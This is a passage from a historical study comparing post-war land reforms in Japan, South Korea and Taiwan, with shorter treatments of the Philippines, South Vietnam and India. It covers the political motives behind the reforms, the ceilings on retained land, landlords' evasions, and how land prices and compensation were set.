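Communism entered American thinking before the second law passed. Fearey (1946), in *Reappraisal of United States Security Interests and Policies in Regard to Japan*, warned in April that lasting economic hardship could reverse Japan's "anti-Soviet, anti-communist tendencies". On 29 May, Ball reported that the Soviet member of the Allied Council had criticised the Japanese government's plan "very strongly". North Korea had redistributed its land in March. These events may have made SCAP less willing to settle for a weak law, but it had rejected the first law before any of them. Ball argued for the one-cho limit on the basis of how many tenants would get land.

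In 1964 Ladejinsky wrote that American influence had decided the timing of Japan's reform but had done little to make it radical. He credited tenant unions, memories of peasant rebellions, the agriculture ministry and even the Japanese communists, whose opposition to the "MacArthur reform" he thought had helped it. This account fits poorly with the cabinet's decision to set a five-cho limit in November 1945 and keep it in March 1946. Ladejinsky was also urging other Asian governments to carry out reforms themselves, and crediting foreigners with making Japan's reform radical would have weakened his case.

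The Foreign Service Journal (2026) quotes MacArthur's claim that land reform did more than any other occupation measure to "cut the ground from under" Japan's communists. That claim concerns the reform's results and is weak evidence of his motives in 1945. The third premise, read strictly, therefore does not hold for Japan. Fear of communism probably strengthened support for a reform that the Americans had ordered for other reasons.

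### Fear without reform: the Philippines

The Philippines had a communist-led rebellion of its own. The Huks had begun as guerrillas fighting the Japanese. They recruited tenants in central Luzon, the rice plain north of Manila, and were strongest around 1950. In 1952 Robert Hardie, an American official who had worked on the Japanese reform, proposed a similar one, in which the state would buy rented land and resell it to the tenants. President Quirino's government rejected the proposal, and the speaker of the lower house called it communist-inspired. The Eisenhower administration, which took office in January 1953, did not insist on it.

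Quirino's successor, Ramon Magsaysay, got a land reform act through Congress in 1955, but landowning families were powerful there and the act was weak. It let an individual keep 300 hectares in one block, about a hundred times the Korean ceiling, and allowed compulsory purchase only if most of the tenants on an estate asked for it. The government bought roughly 20,000 hectares in the next six years, well under 1 per cent of the country's farmland.

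The Philippine Congress passed a stronger land reform code in 1963. Ladejinsky, who had watched a series of earlier reforms fail, declined to predict whether this one would work. Tenants in Pampanga, a province in the old Huk heartland, told him that they had little to sell and little to buy.

The Philippines may not be a fair comparison, because the main Huk leader surrendered in 1954 and the Congress that weakened Magsaysay's bill had less to fear than Quirino had. You's *Inequality and Corruption* compares the Philippines with South Korea and Taiwan and concludes that external communist threats and American pressure largely determined where reform succeeded. The Huks were a domestic rebellion that the army could defeat, whereas South Korea and Taiwan each faced a hostile communist state that claimed their territory.

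### South Vietnam

South Vietnam, which You's comparison leaves out, had both the external threat and the American pressure. When Ngo Dinh Diem took office in Saigon in 1954, the communists were redistributing land in the north and had already given land to peasants in parts of the south during the war against France. Diem depended on American aid, and Ladejinsky was his personal adviser from 1956 to 1961.

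Diem's ordinance of October 1956 let a landlord keep 100 hectares, plus another 15 to pay for ancestor worship. Diem was unwilling to ruin the landowning families who staffed much of his administration. His government distributed about 250,000 hectares, roughly a tenth of the south's rice land. Tenants had to pay for this land, although the communists had already given some of them their fields for free.

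Opinions of Diem's reform differ. Walinsky counts it among Ladejinsky's lesser-known successes, and Ladejinsky wrote in 1964 that Saigon had carried out the essentials before civil war engulfed the country. Both men had reason to judge it generously. In the same article Ladejinsky called West Pakistan's ceiling of 500 irrigated acres "altogether too high", and Diem's ceiling of nearly 250 acres was also far above what most farming families owned.

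South Vietnam tried again in March 1970. President Nguyen Van Thieu's government took most rented land, whatever the size of the owner's holding, and gave it free to the people farming it, while the United States helped to compensate the landlords. The programme transferred over a million hectares in about four years. Chiang and colleagues still count it as only a partial success. The communists were a greater danger in 1970 than in 1956, but many landlords had also fled to the towns years before and could no longer collect rent in villages that the communists controlled or contested.

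### India

Indian communists had organised peasants in Hyderabad, Tanjore and Kerala, but they never threatened the survival of the state as the Chinese communists threatened Taiwan. India is therefore a weaker test of how the communist threat affected land reform. It is a good test of landlords' influence, because in the 1950s it carried out one land reform and failed at another.

The reform India carried out targeted the zamindars, intermediaries whom the British had allowed to collect the land tax and had recognised as owners. The zamindari system covered more than 40 per cent of the country's cultivated land. The states virtually abolished it, which affected some 20 million cultivators, although not all of them gained full rights. Ladejinsky thought the zamindars were the weakest opponents available. A foreign power had created their rights, and abolishing those rights became a symbol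 of independence.

Elsewhere the national Planning Commission urged the states to protect tenants, cap rents and set land ceilings. The states passed many laws, but most of them let landlords take land back for "personal cultivation". This led to mass evictions, which Ladejinsky saw in widely separated parts of the country. Landlords also divided their holdings among relatives before the ceilings took effect. Tenants worked at least 80 million acres, and very little of that land became available for redistribution.

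India had practical difficulties that Japan and Taiwan lacked. Land records were poor, and a third of the rented land belonged to people who owned five acres or less. But some states with determined leaders had overcome these difficulties, so Ladejinsky instead blamed the failure on state politicians and legislatures that did not want the laws to work.

His view of the peasants changed too. For decades he had warned governments that peasants would take the land by force if nobody gave it to them. Then he watched farmers in Maharashtra endure the drought of 1972–73 without protest. A few months later he told a World Bank seminar that anyone waiting for India's peasants to fight for reform would wait "a long, long time". If his later view was right, the politicians who had ignored his warnings had judged the danger better than he had.

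### Rulers who owed the landlords nothing

A rival explanation is that reform succeeded where the rulers did not depend on landlords. Ladejinsky came close to this in 1964 when he wrote that "politicians make or unmake agrarian reforms" and that the result reflects the balance of political forces in a country. He also thought that coercion was almost unavoidable, and that the reforms in Japan and Taiwan were peaceful because landlords knew open resistance would bring drastic punishment.

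The KMT's record is the best evidence for this explanation. On the mainland, where it depended on landlords, it barely acted on its promise of land to the tiller, even while fighting a communist army. In Taiwan it had, as Chiang and colleagues put it, no entrenched ties to the landed elite. The comparison is imperfect because the KMT lost its landlord supporters and learned from its defeat at almost the same time. But the party had known about peasant discontent for twenty years, and the danger had been more immediate on the mainland than in Taiwan.

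Independence from landlords is not enough, because rulers also need a reason to act. Japan's colonial government in Korea owed Korean landlords nothing, but it sided with them against tenants because high rents brought rice to Japan. The British in India had created the zamindars to secure a reliable land tax. The US military government in Korea was the largest landowner on the peninsula and faced a rival giving land away across the border, but it waited two years after the North Korean reform to sell even the formerly Japanese land.

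### The two explanations together

The two explanations are compatible, because a threat gives rulers a reason to take land from landlords and independence from landlords lets them do it. Threatened rulers who depend on landlords should then pass weak laws or leave strong ones unenforced, and rulers who face no threat should leave tenancy alone. The table applies this reasoning to each case.

| Case | Communist threat | Rulers' ties to landlords | Expected result | Actual result |
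|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945–46 | Weak at first | SCAP had none, though the cabinet and Diet had many | Little reform | Thorough reform |
| Taiwan, 1949–53 | Strong | Almost none | Thorough reform | Thorough reform |
| South Korea, 1949–50 | Strong | Many in the assembly, few around the president | Weak or stalled reform | Thorough reform after long bargaining |
| Philippines, 1952–55 | Moderate and fading | Close | Little reform | Under 1 per cent of farmland |
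| South Vietnam, 1956 | Strong | Close | Weak reform | About a tenth of rice land |
| South Vietnam, 1970 | Very strong | Weaker, because landlords had lost control of many villages | Larger reform | Over a million hectares |
| India, zamindars | Moderate | Weak after independence | Some reform | System virtually abolished |
| India, land ceilings | Moderate | Close in the state legislatures | Little reform | Very little land |

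Six of the eight cases fit the combined account, but this overstates the support for it, because it is easy to judge that rulers had close ties to landlords after learning that their reform failed. Only SCAP and the KMT in Taiwan were clearly independent of landlords before the reforms began, because both came from outside and owned little or nothing locally that reform would threaten.

The combined account can explain Japan if it allows motives other than fear of communism. SCAP wanted to break up the society that had gone to war, and that motive was enough because SCAP risked nothing by offending landlords. The communist threat is then one possible motive among several, and independence from landlords is the more general condition. Reform in North Korea also fits this version, since the Soviet authorities wanted support for a new regime and did not need Korean landlords.

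South Korea is the harder exception to explain, because landlords sat in the assembly that wrote the act. One answer is that President Syngman Rhee was independent of them. Fields writes in *Left, Right, and Rhee* that Rhee accepted money from rich landowners but kept them out of his first cabinet, then carried out land reform over the objections of their party, the Korea Democratic Party. But Rhee did not write the act, and the communist threat alone cannot explain why the assembly passed it in 1949, because North Korea's land reform was already a year old when the 1947 bill failed.

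In between, South Korea held its first general election. Unlike the Americans' appointees in the interim legislature, every member of the new assembly had needed votes in a largely rural country. The next election was due in May 1950, weeks after the revised act. Ladejinsky thought Japan was the only Asian country where peasants had learned to use their votes in this way, but Korean politicians seem to have expected Korean peasants to do the same.

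The north may have influenced landlords more than it influenced the government. A United Nations commission estimated that about 1.1 million people from the north were living in the south at the end of 1947, and dispossessed landlords were among them. Southern landlords could learn from them what it was like to lose land without compensation, which made a forced sale at a low price easier to accept. However, South Vietnamese landlords had similar warnings from northern refugees after 1954 and still kept most of their land.

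Korean landlords also had fewer defenders than landlords in Saigon or Manila. Some had collaborated with the Japanese, and like India's zamindars, they had prospered under a foreign government that had since left. Fields argues that nearly all Koreans, including those usually called right-wing, favoured sweeping land reform after liberation. This lack of support for landlords, together with the constitution's promise of land, helps to explain why the landlords in the assembly did not oppose reform outright.

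## Choosing the land and carrying out the transfer

After a land law passed, officials had to match fields to their owners and tenants, decide what land each owner could keep, publish the results, hear objections and record the new owners in the land register.

### From survey to title

Taiwan's American-funded survey of 1951–52 was the most thorough. The 59 local land offices corrected the old records, copied them onto cards and sorted the cards by owner instead of by village. By June 1952, according to Wen, they had listed 611,193 landowning families with 681,154 chia of private farmland, an average of 1.1 chia each.

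South Korea surveyed its farm households to find out how much land was liable to purchase. According to Park's *Land Reform in Korea* (2013), a study for the South Korean finance ministry, the agriculture ministry ordered the national survey on 5 May 1949, days after the assembly had passed the first bill. Each household declared its land, harvest, family members, tools and animals, and the village head checked the form. The ministry wanted the totals by September but did not have them until December. They showed 2.47 million farm households working 2.07 million chongbo, of which 601,049 chongbo, or 29 per cent, was liable to purchase.

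Japan left most of the inquiry to a land commission in each village, whose members already knew who farmed which field.

In Taiwan, staff worked out on paper what each landlord would keep and lose, then checked this in the fields and marked out separate plots for tenants who shared one. The county posted the list of land for 30 days so that owners could point out errors. The landlord then had to hand in his title certificate. If he refused, the county declared it void, and if he would not collect his payment, the county deposited the payment with the local court. Next, the county posted a list of buyers for another 30 days, and each buyer had 20 days to apply. The government employed 32,902 people on this programme and carried it out from January to December 1953.

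Korean farmers had only ten days to object to the lists. In Japan the commissions also put up notices. *Farmers Reading About Land Reforms, 1947*, a press photograph on the website Occupied Japan 1945 - 1952, shows villagers in Saitama, north of Tokyo, gathered at one on 24 June 1947.

Transferring title was the largest clerical task in Japan. The commissions had to check each parcel with the tax office and the land registry. The state bought each parcel before reselling it, so each needed two entries in the register, or about 60 million entries for 30 million parcels. Williamson reports that the registries had almost finished by the deadline of 31 March 1950. By June 1950 the government had spent 13.5 billion yen administering the reform, two-thirds of it on the village commissions.

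South Korea took much longer. North Korea invaded on 25 June 1950, eleven weeks after the work began. Surveyors had to measure any plot whose boundaries differed from the official map, but the government had no money to measure two million plots at once. Many farmers also saw little reason to pay a registration fee for land they already worked. By November 1959 only 650,000 of the 1.55 million households that had received land held a registered title. Park estimates that about 450,000 of the others had already passed their land on informally, despite a ban on selling it before they had paid for it. A temporary law of 1961, later extended to June 1965, allowed the people farming such land to register it.

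### Why Korea and Taiwan began with former Japanese land

Former Japanese land was the easiest to sell, because its owners had gone and its tenants already paid rent to public bodies. Park cites the economist Lee Dae-gun, who argued that the Americans broke the Hague Convention by confiscating private property in occupied Korea. Japan could not effectively object because it was also under American occupation.

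Korea's share of this land was also unusually good, since the New Korea Company held 16.6 per cent of the south's paddy but 13 per cent of all farmland there. The company's tenants worked 27.7 per cent of all farmland, presumably because many also rented or owned other fields, so the sale affected far more farms than the company's holdings suggest. The Americans offered each plot first to the tenant already on it, up to two chongbo per household, and sold 245,554 chongbo, or 91 per cent of the land they had for sale. The republic later confirmed these sales under its own act.

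In Taiwan the Japanese had left 181,490 chia of land, two-thirds of it owned by private companies. In 1946 the government planned to lease this land mainly to cooperative farms of ten or more families. By 1947 it had leased out 106,959 chia to about 130,000 families. Public enterprises, government offices and schools kept the rest, including 59,606 chia that the Taiwan Sugar Corporation ran as its own farms.

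The first sale, in 1948, was meant partly as unemployment relief. The government planned to sell 10,000 chia to 7,000 families and use the money to put another 20,000 families to work clearing waste land. It suspended the scheme in 1949 to concentrate on the rent reduction, and resumed sales in 1951 under new rules. Officials investigated the land, announced what was for sale, screened the applicants and checked every year that the buyers were still farming.

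Wen writes that the experience of selling public land shaped Taiwan's 1953 programme for private land, which also sold each field to the person already farming it. The public sales gave staff practice on land whose owner, the state, had no reason to obstruct them. Japan had no comparable stock of rented public land and had to start with land owned by private landlords.

### The ceilings

The ceilings differed most in how they treated rented land. The table gives the largest area an owner could keep.

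| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented land, owner living elsewhere | None | None | Same as for a resident owner |
| Rented land, owner living in the village | About 1 cho (4 in Hokkaido) | None | 3 chia of average paddy or 6 of average dry land, minus whatever the owner farms himself |
| Land the owner farms himself | About 3 cho (12 in Hokkaido), or more if his family could reasonably work it | 3 chongbo | No limit |

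The Japanese figures are averages, and the limit varied by locality. Hokkaido had higher limits because its farms were much larger.

Taiwan's ceiling on the land a landlord could keep depended on soil quality. Officials had sorted farmland into 26 grades for the rent reduction, and the act of 1953 converted land of every grade into an equivalent area of average paddy, meaning grades 7 to 12. A landlord could keep 3 chia of average paddy, 1.5 chia of the best or 6 chia of the worst. The limit for dry land ranged from 3 to 12 chia. Commissions could go 10 per cent above or below the limit to avoid splitting an awkwardly shaped field.

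South Korea's rule was the strictest on paper, because a landlord could keep no rented land at all. But the list of exemptions was long. It covered:

- vegetable gardens of up to 500 pyong (0.17 chongbo) belonging to people who were not farmers
- orchards, nurseries and mulberry fields
- land that schools, religious bodies and welfare institutions farmed themselves
- land for research, or set aside for roads, reservoirs and other public works
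- up to 0.2 chongbo for the upkeep of each ancestral tomb
- land still under reclamation, or reclaimed after the act

Taiwan exempted similar categories of land, but they covered only 14,140 chia, of which 10,091 were newly reclaimed. Existing religious and ancestral-worship bodies could keep twice as much rented land as an individual.

Japan's law covered farmland, pasture, and any other land that could be turned into farmland. A company could keep farmland that directly served its main business. The largest omission from the law was forest. About 16 per cent of Japan was arable and most of the rest was wooded hillside, so a landlord who lost his rice fields could still own the slopes above them. The government bought about 1.25 million cho of uncultivated land for reclamation, but by June 1950 farmers had received only about a quarter of it. South Korea left out forest too, although Park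 points out that it mattered a good deal to farming. Villagers got firewood and green manure there, and those who owned no woodland still needed the goodwill of those who did.

### One household under three laws

Suppose a family owns five hectares of average paddy in the village where it lives. It farms one and a half hectares and rents out the rest in half-hectare plots to seven tenants. If we ignore the small differences between the local units of area, the three laws treat this family as follows.

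Under the Japanese law, the family keeps the land it farms and one hectare of the land it rents out. Five of the tenants can buy their plots and two go on renting. Under the Korean act, the family keeps only the one and a half hectares it farms, and all seven tenants can buy. Under the Taiwanese act, the limit is three hectares including the land the family farms, so it can keep one and a half hectares of the land it rents out. Four tenants can buy, and three go on renting at capped rents.

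Small changes in the family's circumstances matter a great deal.

| Hectares kept out of five | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family lives in the village and farms 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| The same, on the best grade of paddy | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Family has moved to the city and rents out all five | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The same resident family in Hokkaido | 5 | – | – |

Outcomes varied as much for the tenants as for the landlord. In Japan and Taiwan, someone had to choose which of the seven tenants would become owners, because those on the land the landlord kept got only a lower rent and a safer lease. In Taiwan, officials considered each plot's location, its distance from the landlord's house, and how well off the tenant was.

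### The village commissions

Japanese farmers elected more than 11,000 commissions, on which tenants held five of the ten elected seats and landlords three. A farmer counted as a tenant if he owned less than a third of the land he worked, and an owner counted as a landlord if he did not farm or owned more than twice as much land as he farmed.

Tenants therefore needed support from an owner-cultivator or one of the three other members to win a vote. The commissions planned the purchases and sales, set each parcel's price within the legal maximum and filed the transfer papers. Any change to a remaining lease also needed their approval. Elected prefectural commissions supervised them, under a national commission chaired by the agriculture minister.

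By 1949 most tenants had become owners, and the government changed the voter categories before that August's election. People who rented more than two tan from others now elected two members, those who rented out more than two tan elected another two, and everyone else elected six.

South Korea's committees gave landlords more weight. Each village committee had a chairman and six civilian members, three of them landlords. Higher committees, up to the national one, added civil servants. They reviewed the lists, heard objections and could agree to postpone a purchase.

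Shin and Park disagree about how well this worked. Shin writes that "influential local magnates" usually ran the committees and could delay purchases or sales. Even owners who had given up farming could keep their land temporarily if they convinced the committee they would return to farming. Park sees the committees as impartial mediators that kept disputes out of the courts, and notes that judges usually upheld their decisions. He was writing for a programme that presents South Korea's development as a model for other countries, and his own account of the landlords' forced sales makes it hard to believe that tenants always had a fair hearing. The even split probably helped to avoid open conflict, but it also gave landlords a say in every exception.

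Taiwan's committees, which included both landlords and tenants, first supervised the leases of 1949. In 1953 they screened the land that landlords wanted to keep and valued the sheds, ponds and fruit trees that went with the land to be transferred. They had fewer opportunities for favouritism than the Korean committees, because the act set the ceiling on retained land for every grade of soil, and the county and provincial governments had to approve the results.

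### How landlords tried to keep their land

A landlord who expected to lose a field could evict the tenant and claim to farm it himself, divide it among relatives until each share fell below the ceiling, or sell it before the state bought it. These steps took time, so reformers had to choose a date after which such changes no longer counted.

Japan gave the first claim to buy a field to the tenant who had been farming it on 23 November 1945, eleven months before the second law. A landlord who took a field back in the spring of 1946 could therefore lose it to the tenant he had evicted. The second law also counted a household's land together, so landlords could no longer keep more by dividing it among family members. These rules depended on tenants complaining about a neighbour they had always deferred to, and some would not have dared.

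Taiwan based its decisions on who owned the land on 1 April 1952, more than nine months before the legislature passed the act. The government ignored later transfers unless the owner had died, a court had ordered the transfer, or the state or the tenant had bought the land. The act also treated land worked mainly by hired hands as rented, except for orchards, tea plantations and mechanised farms, so that a landlord could not keep a field by calling his tenant a labourer. Anyone who used violence, threats or fraud to interfere with a purchase, or who damaged the land or removed buildings beforehand, faced up to three years in prison.

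The leases of 1949 also helped, because they remained in force when the land changed hands, so a buyer could not simply remove the tenant. Between 1949 and 1952 the area under lease fell by only 2.9 per cent, mostly because tenants were buying their plots.

South Korea's assembly tried to ban private land sales from the day it passed the reform bill, but the government objected that a law could take effect only once promulgated, and did not enforce the ban. The assembly corrected the wording in February 1950, too late to matter. Park could not establish whether the faulty wording was a mistake or negligence. He writes that landlords meanwhile forced tenants to buy, and that tenants who feared losing their fields had little choice. Shin adds that the price was usually higher than the one the state later charged.

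These private sales were large. By Shin's figures, rented land in the south fell from about 1.47 million chongbo at the end of 1945 to 831,000 in June 1949, before the republic had bought any. The American sale can account for at most 245,554 chongbo of that drop. The remaining 390,000 or so is more than the 331,766 chongbo that the republic later bought from Korean landlords. Some of it must have gone back to landlords who evicted their tenants, and the two counts may not match exactly. Even so, many Korean tenants became owners by buying privately from landlords under the threat of reform, and these sales may have transferred more land than the act itself did.

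Landlords who had kept their land could use the exemptions. Shin reports that they disguised farmland as land for tombs. Each tomb exempted 0.2 chongbo, so a family that claimed ten could keep two chongbo. Others gave their land to schools. Park writes that under the act schools kept only the land they farmed themselves, and that the state bought their rented land on better terms than it gave other owners. This is more precise than Shin's account, which counts school land as excluded from the reform. The better terms applied to any school foundation with a permit by 30 April 1950, so landlords had ten months after the first act to set one up. The state bought about 20,000 hectares from 128 foundations.

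Irregularities continued during the 1950s. Mayors and village heads kept giving land to people who had missed out in 1950, and Park reports that some people used this to acquire property. In February 1960 the ministry began requiring its own approval for each case.

### Taiwan's joint owners

Taiwan's ceiling protected owners of less than three chia only if they owned the land individually. Almost half of Taiwan's landowning families owned land jointly with others. Families commonly divided property equally among sons, and heirs who left a field undivided became co-owners. After two or three generations, a small plot could belong to a group of cousins.

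The 1953 act let the state buy all jointly owned rented land, regardless of area. Co-owners could apply to keep some, up to the ordinary limit, if they were old, widowed, orphaned or disabled and depended on the land for their living, or if they were husband and wife or brothers and sisters who had inherited it. Cousins did not qualify, so if the family in the example above had owned its rented fields with cousins, all seven tenants could have bought the land they rented.

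Kim and Wang point out that historians often overlook the effect of this rule. About 70 per cent of the 143,568 chia that the state bought in 1953 came from about 87,000 joint owners. They lost a little over one chia each on average, well under half of what a single owner of average paddy could keep. Most of the land therefore came from people who shared modest holdings, so the usual description of the programme as the breaking-up of large holdings is misleading.

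The rule had a practical justification. If each co-owner could have kept three chia, ten cousins could have kept thirty between them, and other landlords would have had a reason to add relatives to their titles. Officials would also have had to work out every heir's share in tens of thousands of holdings. But the cut-off date of April 1952 already dealt with new co-owners. People whose grandfathers had not divided the land lost most, and the rule treated them more harshly than a landlord with three chia in his own name.

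### How much land changed hands

In all three places, most people farmed the same fields after the sales as before. South Korea drew up a points system for choosing buyers, with 60 points for family labour, 30 for family size and 10 for tools, but sitting tenants, who bought most of the land, did not need to qualify under it. Shin complains that tenants with large farms therefore gained the most. In Taiwan in 1953, 77 per cent of buyers acquired less than one chia, and 30 families who had been renting large areas bought more than ten chia each.

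| | Area | Buyers | Share of all farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, to July 1950 | 1.94 million cho bought, 1.91 million resold | 4.75 million | About 38 per cent |
| South Korea, former Japanese land | 245,554 chongbo | 727,632 households | About 12 per cent |
| South Korea, land of Korean owners | 331,766 chongbo | 918,548 households | About 16 per cent |
| Taiwan, public land, 1948–53 | 63,000 chia | 121,953 families | About 7 per cent |
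| Taiwan, private land, 1953 | 143,568 chia | 194,823 families | About 17 per cent |

The area figures are more reliable than the numbers of buyers. The Japanese agriculture ministry, in *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, gives 4.75 million buyers, but only two-thirds of Japan's roughly 5.7 million farm households rented land. Many families probably appear more than once because they bought several parcels. In Korea, Shin gives 554,067 buyers in the American sale, but the ministry's later total for the same area is 727,632. Shin's overall figure of 1.65 million also counts families who bought both kinds of land twice, so Park's 1.55 million may be closer.

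The ministry also gives a smaller area for Japan, 1.74 million hectares bought from landlords. Williamson's larger figure probably includes farmland the state acquired in other ways, such as payment for taxes. By his figures, the share of Japan's farmland worked by tenants fell from 46 to 11 per cent.

Shin concludes that South Korea's reform reached some 70 per cent of its goal, with a total of 577,320 chongbo against about 834,000. A second count, by the agricultural cooperatives, is lower, at 470,022 chongbo, because it leaves out land lost in the war. The 70 per cent overstates what the republic itself achieved, because both the total and the goal include former Japanese land that the Americans had already sold. The republic bought 55 per cent of the 601,049 chongbo that the 1949 survey marked for purchase from other owners. Landlords had sold much of the rest in the meantime or claimed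 an exemption for it. South Korea had the strictest of the three ceilings but the largest shortfall, and the delay, the missing cut-off date and the landlords' seats on the committees all contributed to it.

Taiwan met its more modest aim almost exactly. In 1953 the state bought about 56 per cent of the private land under lease, while landlords legally kept 36 per cent and about 6 per cent was exempt. Sales of public land continued until 1958, by which time 139,688 buyers had bought some. Kim and Wang calculate that tenants fell from 36.3 to 21.5 per cent of farm households between 1950 and 1961, and that in the median township the share of households that owned all their land rose from 32 to 64 per cent.

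## Setting the price and paying the landlords

When the state took land and resold it, the price, the form of payment (money or grain) and the payment period determined how buyers, landlords and the state shared the cost. To compare the three reforms, suppose a hectare of average paddy yields 100 sacks of rice a year. Under the old rents, its tenant paid about 50 sacks a year in Japan and Taiwan and 55 to 60 in Korea.

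### What rent controls did to land prices

All three governments limited rents before they bought any private land, and this reduced the land's value. The effect is clearest in Taiwan. The 1949 cap limited rent to 37.5 per cent of a standard yield, which local committees set for each grade of land and did not change during the lease. On the example hectare, the rent fell from 50 sacks to 37.5 and stayed there even if the tenant raised his harvest to 120.

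The rent cap lowered land prices because landlords earned less from the land and buyers could not remove the tenant. A farmer who wanted to work the land himself therefore had little reason to buy it. According to Taiwan Review's *Steps in the Implementation of Land Reform in Taiwan* (1953), tenanted land often sold for two-thirds as much as owner-farmed land of the same grade. Surveys put the price of land at about seven times the annual rent, or 262.5 sacks for the example hectare under the cap. At the same multiple, the old rent of 50 sacks would have made the hectare worth 350 sacks. The multiple may have been different before 1949, but both comparisons suggest that the cap cost landlords a quarter to a third of the value of their land.

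Between 1949 and the end of 1952, 35,165 tenants in Taiwan bought 20,108 chia of rented land privately, and the yearly total rose from 773 chia to 10,093. The government saw these purchases as preparation for the compulsory sales. One magazine argued that if the compulsory sales had come first, the price would have been too high for the tenants and the landlords would have been unwilling to give up their land.

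Prices fell further after the government published its draft bill in 1952. By March 1953 tenanted land generally sold for less than two and a half years' crop, the price set by the new act, and officials offered this as evidence that the act was fair. But landlords who sold in 1952 knew that the state was about to buy their land at a fixed price, so the market price partly reflected the reform itself.

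During the war, Japan's government had frozen rents at their September 1939 level and, from 1941, controlled land prices. The first land reform law required tenants to pay rent in cash. South Korea's 1945 rent cap probably lowered land prices too, but landlords there were also selling because they expected a reform, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### Japan: a price in yen

Officials calculated Japan's land price in late 1945 for the first reform law, and the second law kept it. The Supreme Court of Japan set out the calculation when it ruled on a landowner's claim for more money. The calculation starts from what a farmer who owned one tan (a tenth of a cho) of average paddy would earn from it.

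| Step | Yen per tan |
|---|---|
| Two koku of rice, the part delivered to the state at 150 yen a koku and the rest at 75 | 234.36 |
| Add other income from the field | 14.39 |
| Subtract the cost of production | 212.37 |
| Subtract a profit for the farmer, 4 per cent of the cost | 8.50 |
| Yearly return on owning the land | 27.88 |
| Capital that would earn this return at 3.68 per cent, the yield on government bonds | 757.60 |

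The average tan of paddy had an official rental value of 19.01 yen. Officials divided 757.60 yen by this value to get 39.85, which they rounded up to 40. They could then set the maximum price of any paddy field at 40 times its registered rental value. A 1943 bank survey had found that dry fields sold for 59 per cent as much as paddy, and the same steps gave a multiple of 48 for them.

The landlord received more than the buyer paid. His rent was 39 per cent of the crop, or 0.78 koku, for which the state paid him 55 yen a koku. After taxes and other charges he had 36.01 yen a year, equivalent to a capital of 978.53 yen. The state paid the difference between this sum and the buyer's price as a bonus of 220 yen a tan, though according to Grad only on an owner's first three cho. A landlord who bought government bonds with the money would have earned about as much in yen as he had from his controlled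 rent.

For one cho, the buyer owed 7,576 yen and the landlord received up to 9,776. At first this was more than a token price. The annual crop was 20 koku, worth 3,000 yen at the producers' price of 150 yen per koku, so the buyer owed about two and a half years' crop. Taiwan charged almost exactly the same multiple of the annual crop in 1953.

But the land price stayed fixed in yen while the price of rice rose more than fortyfold. The table's rice prices for 1945, 1949 and 1950 come from Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform*, and the 1948 price comes from Grad.

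| | Official price of a koku | Buyer's price, as a share of one year's crop | Landlord's payment with bonus, as a share of one year's crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1945 | 150 yen | 253% | 326% |
| 1948 | 1,750 yen | 22% | 28% |
| 1949 | 4,600 yen | 8% | 11% |
| 1950 | 6,200 yen | 6% | 8% |

Grad gives a price of 300 yen for the end of 1945, which probably reflects an increase soon after the officials made their calculations. At that price, the buyer already owed the value of only one and a quarter years' crops.

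A Japanese tenant who paid in full for his land in 1948 gave up about a fifth of a crop at the official price. Grad put the cost that year at 6.6 per cent, but he assumed that the farmer sold more than half his rice on the village black market, where it fetched 8,000 yen a koku. Writers often repeat a figure of 5 per cent of a year's yield. Ouchi gives this figure for 1950, when most of the land had already changed hands, and his own rice price makes it nearer 6.

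Tenants who paid by instalments gained most. Ouchi and Williamson say tenants had 24 years to pay, and Grad says 30. Over 24 years at 3.2 per cent interest, equal instalments come to about 457 yen a year for one cho. In late 1945 that was 15 per cent of the value of the crop. In 1950 it was the price of 11 kilograms of rice, while one cho produced three tonnes. Ouchi remarks that by then nobody needed to pay by instalments.

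The landlord lost as much as the buyer gained. By 1950 the full payment he received for a cho would buy about as much rice as he had once collected in rent in two months. By Grad's figures, a tan of paddy in 1937 had cost nearly nine times the value of its yearly crop. Williamson thought the shortage of land had pushed pre-reform prices well above what farming could justify, so the 1937 price may be a poor guide to what the land was worth to a farmer. Even so, the payment was far below any reasonable estimate of the land's value.

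Several decisions led to this result. Grad writes that the government could not recognise black-market prices without wrecking its price controls. It could have given the landlords bonds payable in rice, but the reform was supposed to replace rents in kind, which its supporters called "medieval". Most members of the Diet in December 1945 expected little land to change hands and paid little attention to the price. SCAP's experts noticed the consequences but had no particular sympathy for landlords and left the price alone, so the Americans allowed the harshest part of the Japanese reform without ordering it.

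### South Korea: a price in grain

Korean politicians debated the price as a multiple of the annual crop, so inflation could not change what the buyers owed. Shin gives the terms of each proposal, converted here into sacks for the example hectare.

| Proposal | Landlord receives | Buyer pays | Buyer's payment each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill in the interim legislature, 1947 | 300 | 300 | 20 for 15 years |
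| Agriculture ministry, November 1948 | 150 | 120 | 20 for 6 years |
| Assembly committee, March 1949 | 300 | 300 | 30 for 10 years |
| Assembly bill, April 1949 | 150 | 125 | 25 for 5 years |
| Assembly committee, January 1950 | 240 | 240 | 30 for 8 years |
| Act of March 1950 | 150 | 150 | 30 for 5 years |

The final act charged buyers half as much as the committee's first proposal, but their yearly payment was the same because the assembly had shortened the payment period. Under two of the proposals, including the April bill that the government sent back, the state would have paid part of the price.

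Thirty sacks a year was about half the old rent and slightly less than the one-third cap. But the new owners also had to pay tax. Shin calculates that a farmer with one chongbo paid 30 per cent of an average harvest for the land, 23 per cent in land income tax and about 10 per cent in other levies, many of them imposed during the Korean War. This left him 37 sacks out of 100, less than he had kept as a tenant. The comparison slightly understates the reform's benefits, because the government would have had to raise money for the war even if the landlords had kept the land. But it shows that buyers gained little in the first five years. By 1954, when they should have finished paying, they still owed 43 per cent of the grain.

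The landlords received certificates for a quantity of grain, and the state promised to pay the grain's value in won each year, at the official price. Large landlords lost part of their claim on a sliding scale, from 3 per cent of anything above 75 suk (a suk of grain is about 180 litres) to 47 per cent of anything above 10,000. If the rates applied in bands, like an income tax, a landlord with a claim of 1,000 suk lost about 13 per cent. Most landlords lost nothing this way, since 82 per cent of the 169,803 were due less than 50 suk.

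Late payment did more damage. The state paid nearly everything due in 1950 and 1951, two-thirds of what was due in 1952, about 2 per cent in 1953 and nothing in 1954. Shin reports that landlords had received 28 per cent of their compensation by then. That percentage is calculated in won, and the sum due each year rose nineteenfold between 1950 and 1954 as the official price of grain went up, so the later, mostly unpaid instalments weigh more heavily. If every instalment represented the same quantity of grain, the state had paid for about half of the grain.

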